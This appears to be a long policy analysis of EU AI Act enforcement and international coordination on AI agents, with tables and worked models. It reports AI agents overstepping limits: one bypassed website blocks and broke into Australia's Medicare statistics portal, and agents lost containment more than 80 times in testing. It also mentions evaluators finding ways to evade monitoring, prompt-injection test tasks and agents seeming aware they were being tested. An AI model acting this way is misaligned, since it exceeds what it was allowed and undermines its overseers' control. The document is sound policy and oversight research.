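Critics of the Commission doubt that it will use its powers firmly enough to matter. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was among them, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. DIGITAL SME complained that Europe had said nothing about the first known autonomous break-in. Four months into enforcement, the AI Office has asked many questions but has not publicly required any company to change anything.

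The Commission replies that the threat of enforcement already changes how companies behave. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) says the EU relies on the duty to assess and reduce risks, backed by the threat of large fines or even bans. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A month earlier, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

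A simple calculation supports the Commission's emphasis on the market. If the developer with a turnover of €20 billion makes a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €4 billion, more than six times the maximum fine. Even delaying a new model in Europe by a few months could cost more than the fine. The loss would also start at once, while an appeal against a fine could take years.

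There is also some evidence that the threat works. Most leading developers signed the voluntary Code, and OpenAI reported the German wiki case although it may not have had to. But the companies had other reasons to cooperate, such as bad publicity and pressure from American authorities, so it is hard to tell how much the Act added. There is equally concrete evidence that the threat does not work. OpenAI sent no formal report about RubyGems, and the documents that it and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. All of this evidence concerns what the companies disclose. If the Commission publishes their answers about what they have changed, it should be clearer whether the threat has made them contain their agents better.

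The threat of a ban is also weak because the Commission would find it painful to carry out. Withdrawing the Californian developer's model would immediately stop the Dublin firm's agent and those of thousands of other European businesses that had done nothing wrong. It might also provoke the American government. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Still, the fine shows that the Commission will penalise a large American company when it has a finished case.

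A narrower restriction would be a more credible threat. Article 93 allows the Commission to limit a model's availability without removing it from the market. It could, for example, keep a developer's next model off the EU market until the developer has shown how it contains its agents during testing, while existing customers keep using the current one. The developer would lose part of the advantage of its new model, and the Dublin firm's agent would keep working. To justify this, the AI Office would need to reach a conclusion about the developer's containment before the new model came out, but in the 132 days after the Hugging Face attack it had only asked about that containment.

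## The argument that oversight requires governments to coordinate

The AI Office can question OpenAI about an escaped agent and keep a model off the European market, but it has no power to inspect a model developer's laboratory in San Francisco. Limits like this lead some people to conclude that no government can oversee AI agents alone. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI agents cause harm across borders.
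2. Companies outside the EU build the strongest models, and the EU's main lever over them is access to its market.
3. That lever is weak against harm done before release, or by models that never go on sale in the EU.
4. Competition makes it costly for one jurisdiction to be strict while others are lax.
5. Governments would oversee agents better together than apart.

The argument's conclusion is that oversight requires governments to coordinate, which can range from sharing information to setting binding limits and checking compliance. Here, a task "requires" coordination only if a government cannot do it with its own powers. If help from other governments would just make the task cheaper, faster or more complete, the task benefits from coordination but does not require it.

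Several governments can also provide much of the oversight separately, each under its own law, so the weakness of each government alone doesn't show that they must agree on anything. In the autumn of 2026, the AI Office questioned OpenAI, Australia reviewed a breach by one of OpenAI's agents, and California sued the company.

### Harm across borders

The Australian case began on 18 June 2026, when OpenAI's research team had an internal model look up public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). When websites blocked the agent, it looked for other ways in. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's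 public models, read parts of the portal's program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The long delay before the Australian public heard about the breach was the more serious problem.

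| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI finds the breach at some point in this period and has documented it by the end |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knows, but Australia does not |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI has emailed the agency, and the public does not yet know |

A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days. If the EU's Code of Practice covered the case, its five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have required OpenAI to report by 17 August at the latest. But a deadline would not have made OpenAI notice sooner, and it noticed only during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. Australia was partly responsible for the last 14 days. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost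 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

Australia was able to respond to the OpenAI Medicare breach without other governments. Less than seven weeks after disclosing it, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as already decided, although the recommendation is only to consider it. The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised, promised money for cyber defences and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to answer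 questions in Sydney.

However, Australia could do all this only because OpenAI had told it about the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI also has business and a reputation to protect in Australia. A developer with neither could have ignored the inquiry, and Australia would have struggled to collect a fine from it.

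Coordination would not have helped in August either, because there is no sign that any government knew about the breach then, and governments can only share what they know. The case therefore supports first requiring developers to report such events, and then arranging for governments to share the reports. If the AI Office had received a report in August, it could have warned Canberra the same day.

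The premise is true of agents that are good at hacking and have internet access. It matters much less for ordinary agents. When the refund agent in Lyon pays the wrong customer, the shop, its customer and a French authority can resolve the mistake themselves.

### European rules for foreign developers

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament doubt Europe's influence on AI because most leading developers are based elsewhere. Their location matters less in law than this suggests, because the EU needs no foreign government's permission to regulate a company that places a model on the EU market.

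EU rules may protect people outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. It occurs when a company finds it easier to follow EU rules everywhere than to run its European business differently. Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must target something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers, and the company must find it hard or expensive to make a separate version of its product for Europe.

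Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this idea to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread, both through companies' products and through other countries' laws. They thought the spread through products was most likely among large American technology companies selling high-risk systems. They published before lawmakers had settled the rules on GPAI models, so their forecast is only indirect evidence about whether the duties on model developers will spread.

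For those duties, much depends on Bradford's last condition. The Californian developer, which has a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, trains each model once for the whole world. If the EU requires better protection of the model's weights, the developer has to protect every copy, which benefits customers everywhere, because a thief could steal the same weights from a server in Texas.

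A rule that delays release is much easier to confine to Europe. In three months the developer sells about €5 billion of services worldwide, including €1 billion in the EU. If waiting three months for extra tests costs it a tenth of its sales in that period, a worldwide delay costs €500 million and a European one €100 million. The developer would therefore probably release the model elsewhere first. People in Canada, including anyone who wanted to attack a European company, would then be able to use it before the tests were complete.

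A developer can also leave the EU market if a rule costs it more than it earns there. A company with few European customers has less reason to comply, which may partly explain why no major Chinese developer has signed the Code. The Brussels effect is therefore a good objection to the claim that governments must coordinate on rules for security, documentation and testing during development, but a poor one for rules on when a model is released or whether a company may train it at all.

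### Harm before release

The EU has the least power over a model while its developer is still testing it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an internal model, and it is still disputed whether the Act covers unreleased models. Even on the Commission's reading, which relies on effects in the EU market, the Act would be hard to apply to a breach of an Australian server.

The government of the place where a developer works is in a stronger position. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the public. Neither law depends on whether a model is on sale. Bonta alleges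 that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that it admitted to his office losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled, so the allegations remain unproven. In one of them, Bonta refers to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If he means the Medicare portal, his claim goes further than Australia's own account.

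California's suit is the best evidence that governments do not always need to coordinate to oversee models in testing. If California wins, a single state will have changed how one of the world's leading developers tests its agents, which will also make people in other countries safer.

But the EU and Australia cannot rely on California. The attorney general filed the suit four months after the attack became public, and the case may take years. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so even its home state has had trouble finding out what happened. Congress may also limit California's power to act. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general, including Bonta, opposed a proposal in Congress to override state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge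 Congress to Stand Up* (2025). And because Bonta acts for the people of California, he could settle on terms that do nothing for Australia. He also has little power over a developer in China.

Independent evaluators working inside AI laboratories could also substitute for coordination between governments. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, an evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

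Such evaluators can find problems before an agent escapes. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. The AI Office has not announced any comparable inspection. But the evaluators have no power to stop a test, and they work only by agreement with the companies, which a reckless developer is unlikely to give. Published findings would help every government at once and reduce the need for governments to send their own inspectors, but governments would still need the power to act on those findings.

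### What strictness costs a government

A hypothetical example with numbers makes the claim about competition easier to examine. Two jurisdictions, A and B, are each home to leading developers and can each choose strict or lax rules for them. Both start with 10 points. If either chooses lax rules, accidents at its developers take 3 points from each jurisdiction, because the harm crosses borders. Strict rules prevent these accidents, but the jurisdiction that adopts them loses 1 point to compliance.

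The three versions in the table differ only in how much business the strict jurisdiction loses and the lax one gains when one is strict and the other lax. In the first, 3 points of business move from the strict jurisdiction to the lax one. In the second, the strict one still loses 3 points, but the lax one gains only 1, perhaps because many customers distrust its products. In the third, no business moves, because each jurisdiction applies its rules to everyone who sells there, so developers gain nothing by moving. Each cell gives A's points and then B's.

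| Version | Both strict | A strict, B lax | A lax, B strict | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxity always pays | 9, 9 | 3, 10 | 10, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Strictness pays if the other is strict | 9, 9 | 3, 8 | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Market access makes strictness pay regardless | 9, 9 | 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 4, 4 |

**Each side does better with lax rules, whatever the other does.** If B is strict, A gets 9 points by being strict and 10 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. The same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 4 points each, although they would each get 9 if both were strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict would not be enough, because each side gains a point by breaking it. They would need an agreement with checks and a penalty for cheating.

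**Being strict is better if the other side is strict.** If B is strict, A now gets 9 points by being strict and only 8 by being lax. If B is lax, A still does better by being lax. Each side therefore wants to be strict only if it expects the other to be strict too. Reliable information about what the other is doing could be enough to get both to 9.

**Market access makes strict rules the better choice for A whatever B does.** By being strict, A gets 9 points instead of 7 if B is also strict, and 6 instead of 4 if B is lax, so no agreement is necessary. A would still be 3 points worse off if B chose lax rules by mistake or for political reasons.

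In all three versions, strictness pays for a jurisdiction when

h > c + b

where h is the harm it avoids at home, c is the cost of compliance, and b is the business it loses by being strict or would gain by being lax. With h = 3 and c = 1, strictness pays whenever b is less than 2. The harm that a jurisdiction spares its neighbours does not appear in the formula, which is why two sensible governments can both choose lax rules.

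Which version is closest to reality therefore depends on where the harm falls, what the rules cost, and how much business moves. The Medicare breach harmed Australia, so California would have gained little by preventing it. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, gave the United States a direct reason to care. If most of the harm from agents falls on people near the developer, governments need less persuading to be strict.

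How much business moves depends on the type of rule. When the EU requires every chatbot sold in Europe to identify itself as a machine, a developer gains nothing by moving to another country, because the rule still applies to its European sales. The third version describes such rules well. But if one country forbids its developers to train a certain kind of model, competitors abroad can still train it, attract the best engineers and sell the result in most of the world. Either of the first two versions is more realistic for that kind of law.

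The table fits the EU poorly and the United States and China better. The EU has few leading developers, so it risks less business by regulating development strictly, but it also prevents little harm by doing so, because most of the dangerous tests take place elsewhere.

Governments' actions in 2026 are mild evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. Australia plans to create a regulator without waiting for other countries, and California sued one of its most valuable companies. But neither has limited what developers may train, which is where a strict government would have the most to lose. The companies' statements suggest the second version. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and Pusateri offered to work on safety standards "for the entire industry". Companies might say this because they would accept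 rules that also bind their competitors, or because they want to sound cooperative and give up nothing by saying it.

### Whether governments would do better together

Even if each government is weak alone, a joint arrangement could be worse because it might be too slow to matter. The standards for the AI Act are late even within a single legal system. Governments that distrust each other would be unlikely to agree on technical rules faster, and agents would keep improving in the meantime.

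A common rule may also be only as strict as the least willing government will accept. Suppose three governments want developers to test each new model for 60, 30 and 5 working days before release. If each can block the rule and none will accept more than it wants, they will agree on 5. The usual remedy is to make the common rule a minimum, so that the strictest government can keep its 60 days. That works as long as being stricter than the others doesn't put it at too great a disadvantage. Companies could also argue against the 60 days by citing the international agreement as evidence that 5 are enough.

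The risk of one mistake spreading everywhere is greatest when governments accept each other's tests. Suppose each government's evaluator misses a dangerous ability in one out of ten dangerous models. If two governments test separately and their errors are independent, both will miss it in one case out of a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If one government adopts the other's result instead, the rate stays at one in ten, and the missed models go on sale in both places. Evaluators tend to use similar methods, so their errors are not fully independent and a second test helps less than this calculation suggests. The benefit is still a reason for governments to keep some separate tests when they share results.

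All of these objections are much stronger against a single set of rules that every government must accept than against sharing information. The AI Office can tell the Australian government about a breach without the two first agreeing on how many days of testing are enough.

### Which tasks require coordination

The answer differs so much between tasks that a general claim about "oversight" is not very useful.

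| Task | What one government can do alone | What other governments add | Does the task require them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about incidents | Demand reports from developers that work or sell in its territory | Reports about other developers and victims, and a check on what companies disclose | No, but it benefits greatly |
| Testing models | Test any model it can get access to | Staff, computing power and sometimes access to unreleased models | Usually not |
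| Avoiding repeated assessments | Accept foreign results on its own initiative | Acceptance of its own results abroad | Only if recognition is to be mutual |
| Setting thresholds | Set its own | Fewer differences for companies to exploit | No, unless the threshold triggers a limit on development |
| Limiting development | Limit developers in its territory | Limits on developers elsewhere, and ways to check them | Yes, if the limit is to hold worldwide |

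Sharing incident reports is probably the form of coordination that would help most for the least effort. OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control. The Australian inquiry heard that it has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The AI Office has asked for a list of every time OpenAI's models breached containment. Each of these counts something different, so a regulator that has only one cannot tell what is missing. For example, the Medicare agent was supposed to search the internet, so OpenAI could argue that it never breached containment and leave it off the AI Office's list. An official in Brussels who had spoken to officials in Canberra would notice the omission. Confidentiality rules and California's lawsuit may limit what the authorities can tell each other, but even a shared format with dates, models and affected organisations would help. OpenAI's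 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls such incidents an "emerging global challenge".

**Joint testing** matters more for small authorities than for large ones. With enough staff, the AI Office could test every important model on the European market by itself. It has a few dozen people for this, so it would benefit much from dividing the work with other countries. Even a government that can test alone may need help with a model that a foreign developer keeps in-house, since the developer may give access only to authorities in its own country.

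Governments' recognition of each other's assessments mainly saves time and money. If five governments each required 20 working days of tests, one after another, a developer would wait 100 working days, compared with 20 if four of them accepted the first result. Running the tests at the same time would save just as many days and keep the advantage of a second opinion, but the developer would have to support five teams at once.

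Common thresholds are merely convenient when crossing one triggers only paperwork and tests. A developer can check its model against 10^25 operations in Europe and a different figure in California, and comply with both rules. Common thresholds become important if a developer that crosses one must stop training, because it could then train the model wherever the threshold is higher.

The argument succeeds for **checked limits on development**. Suppose the United States barred its developers from training agents that can break into hardened networks until they could reliably contain such agents. The Californian developer would stop, but a competitor in China could continue, and its agents could attack American networks as easily as any others. The American limit would still remove one source of danger, and if the competitor were six months behind, it would delay the first such agents by about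 six months. To extend that delay, the United States would need China to adopt the limit too. Each side would want proof that the other was complying, since either could gain by cheating if the first version of the table is right.

Only governments with developers close to the level in question would need to take part in such a limit. In late 2026, those are mainly the United States and China. The EU and Australia could press for a limit or help check compliance, but they could not bring one about by themselves. Their consent would be essential only if developers could escape the limit by moving to Europe or Australia, or by renting enough computing power there.

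## What governments already do together

Governments mostly use the main international arrangements on AI to compare testing methods, agree on how to describe incidents and issue declarations. None of these arrangements limits what a developer may train or lets one government inspect a laboratory in another country.

| Arrangement | United States and China | What it can do | Binding? | Work on agents |
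|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes, 10 members | US belongs, China does not | Run joint tests and write guidance on testing | No | A joint test of agents, with guidance to follow |
| Council of Europe convention, 21 signatories | US has signed, China has not | Oblige governments to protect rights | Yes, once in force | Nothing specific |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | US belongs to the G7, China does not | Collect developers' accounts of how they manage risk | No | General questions about advanced AI |
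| OECD incident framework | US belongs to the OECD, China does not | Offer a common format for describing incidents | No | Can describe agents' incidents like any others |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 193 states | Both belong | Assess evidence and hold discussions | No | The panel tracks agents' progress |
| AI summits | Varies | Issue declarations | No | The Paris text of November 2026 covers loss of control |

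### The network of AI institutes

The most practical cooperation takes place among government bodies that test AI. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator.

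The new name drops the word "safety", which suits the Network because its members try to agree on how to measure a model's abilities and leave each government to decide which models are too dangerous. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

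In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and presented their first guidance on best practice. It covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep logs. The members plan to agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents. Singapore's institute has already published advice on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone.

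This guidance is voluntary, and the Network cannot demand access to a model. The AI Office has that power under the Act, but CAISI relies on agreements with developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

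### The joint test of agents

The Network's third joint exercise was about agents. Nine of the ten members took part, and the United States is not listed among them. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they did not name the models.

Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models, acting as agents, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents could call tools, such as a program for sending money, but the tools only simulated these actions.

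| Task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Find a fake passport | Refusing |
| A harmless request that leads the agent to a hidden malicious instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Not carrying out the hidden instruction, without refusing the user's own request |
| A harmless request that is vague or risky | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | Leaving out the password or asking the user |

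The larger model, whose weights are not public, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller, open model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the Network's previous exercise, which used conversations, the best results were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that models are less safe when they can act. Results were slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but only for the larger model.

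An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous. In the harmless tasks, it also failed if it could not get its tools to work, and such failures were common, at about 30% in English. Both poor tool use and unsafe behaviour therefore lower the pass rate. A more capable agent might pass more of the harmless tasks by completing them, but it might also complete more of the harmful ones.

The UK led the other half, on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the UK, Australia and the AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and generate per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but had little effect on the other's. UK AISI warns that more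 capable models may benefit more from extra tokens, so evaluators should not assume that 2.5 million are enough for agents in late 2026.

### Why the results were hard to compare

The institutes had taken the tasks from several public collections, which hid malicious instructions in different ways. Translation also caused problems, because an agent could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. In the cybersecurity half, agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

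People also disagreed about what was safe, such as whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some graders gave a firm pass or fail, while others more readily marked the answer as impossible to assess.

Two other models also graded the agents' behaviour, and on average they disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the models classified the request as harmless. In most languages the models were more lenient than the human graders, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a simple correction would not fix their grading.

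The number of tasks limits the precision of the results as well. For a pass rate p measured on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model passed 46% of 156 tasks in one language, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so it might pass anywhere from 38% to 54% of a much larger set of similar tasks. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks, or 624 per language. The 24-point gap between the larger model's best and worst languages is too big to be chance alone, but faulty translations may explain part of it.

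Some agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for a US social security number application, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. In a real office, it might have refused, or it might have done the same thing without the advice.

These difficulties matter if governments want to accept each other's test results. Two institutes could report different pass rates for the same agent because one counts a broken tool as a failure and the other leaves it out. South Korea and Singapore have since tested agents for data leaks in a more realistic workplace setting. According to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, leaks often occurred because agents misunderstood the context or invented details, and some assumed that an action had succeeded when it had not.

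### A treaty awaiting ratification

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the convention, including the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications would have to come from member countries such as Norway or the UK. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if all four came in mid-December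 2026, it would not apply until 1 April 2027.

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so European providers of agents should notice little difference. The convention could matter more in countries without a comparable law. It also handles testing more usefully than the Act does. Article 3 of the convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that might reach people's medical records during a test could therefore be covered, even if its developer never meant to release it.

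Article 25 requires governments to exchange information "as appropriate" about significant effects of AI on these values, including risks that arise in research. Of these arrangements, it comes closest to imposing a duty to warn another country. But it sets no deadline and might not cover a break-in that exposes only a company's commercial files.

### The G7 and OECD reporting frameworks

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Under its reporting framework, developers voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes the answers. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 updated the framework in May 2026, adding more data sources. When G7 leaders met in Évian the following month, they discussed sharing information about incidents but did not mention the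 Hiroshima process in their final texts. Governments in other countries can read how a developer says it isolates agents during tests, but the developer does not have to report each time an agent gets out.

The OECD's common framework for incidents is a format for describing them so that reports from different countries can be compared. The European Commission is seeking to align the rules for high-risk systems with it, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the framework does not oblige anyone to file a report. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it could not have recorded the Medicare breach before the Australian public learned of it.

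As of July 2025, international bodies had called for AI incident reporting but had not put it into practice, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Reporting is more developed in nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. This suggests that AI models in testing could also have their own system. Wei and Heim also warn that a single system rarely works well for both learning from accidents and punishing those responsible, because companies that fear a fine are less willing to report voluntarily.

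### The United Nations and the summits

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report appeared in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that it found the length of software tasks agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

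Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, including countries with no AI institute. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate for sessions after that.

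A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and the UK refused. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

Two further meetings in November 2026 dealt more directly with loss of control. In Paris, nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed a declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders represented Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did the United States or China.

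The developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage. But the promise is voluntary, and the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories promised less on incidents. They committed to sharing information in general, but agreed only that it was worth "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

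Barbados and the UN hosted the second meeting in Bridgetown on 23 November. It ended with a call for governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near-misses so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), but his request creates no duty to report them.

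### The American and Chinese arrangements

The US government learns a good deal about unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. The Treasury and two security agencies lead this work, and Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether CAISI's tests will be connected to it. The Network does not oblige the US government to share its findings. A separate American initiative, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the EU, but it deals with supply chains for chips and minerals.

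China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish it. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought it offered China good publicity but no clear commitments. At home, China has required generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government since 2023, but this rule does little for a foreign company whose computers a Chinese agent has entered.

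The Network tests agents but does not include China, so the United States and China meet mainly in the UN, which has no technical programme for such tests. The two countries could begin joint testing with open models and public tasks, so neither would have to reveal its most capable systems.

### What the EU may share

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, source code and anything whose disclosure could undermine an investigation. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. The same protection covers the documents and incident reports that model developers send to the AI Office under Articles 53 and 55.

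Authorities within the EU can still exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with other countries' "regulatory authorities" where necessary, but only under a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Even with such an arrangement, it is unclear whether the AI Office's closest partners, the UK institute and CAISI, would qualify, because they test models but do not regulate them.

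The AI Office can share its testing methods and published results without such an arrangement, and it can probably also pass on a bare warning. Suppose a developer's report lists the servers its agent entered and describes how the agent got out of the test environment. The AI Office could tell a foreign government that someone had entered a particular server on a particular day. The description of the test environment may be a trade secret, but the foreign government might need it to judge whether the agent could return.

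Most of the AI Office's documented work with the UK institute has avoided the problem of sharing developers' confidential information. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, which used open models and public tasks. In April 2024, the EU and the United States agreed that the AI Office and the American institute would hold a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. That agreement concerns scientific information, so it doesn't settle whether either side may pass on a developer's confidential reports.

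### One agent in three countries

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent escapes from a test at the Californian developer's laboratory. It enters the computers of a freight company in Marseille, a university in Melbourne and a port in Bridgetown. It copies passwords and staff records but damages nothing. The developer discovers this on 4 March. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, but the agent runs on a new model that is not on sale.

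| Who would tell whom | Duty under present arrangements | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells the AI Office | Five days under the Code, if the Act covers the test and the break-in counts as a serious incident | 9 March |
| The developer tells the French authorities | "As appropriate" under Article 55, on the same conditions | None |
| The developer tells California | 15 days under SB 53, if the event is a "critical safety incident" | 19 March |
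| The freight company tells the French data protection authority | 72 hours under EU data protection law, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Depends on when the company finds out |
| The developer tells the university or the port | None under the Act or the international arrangements described here | None |
| The AI Office tells Australia or Barbados | None, though it may send a warning | None |

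Nobody can report anything until the developer notices, and the Medicare case shows that this may take weeks instead of three days. Even then, the AI Office may receive no report if the developer argues that the Act exempts unreleased models, or that copying passwords is not a serious incident. California may not receive one either, because under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, so the duty to report would depend largely on how the agent escaped.

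If the developer reports on 9 March, the AI Office can alert the French authorities, who can tell the freight company to change its passwords. The company then has 72 hours to report the breach, starting when it knows that the agent copied staff records. Without the alert, the company might never discover the breach, and its duty to report it would not begin.

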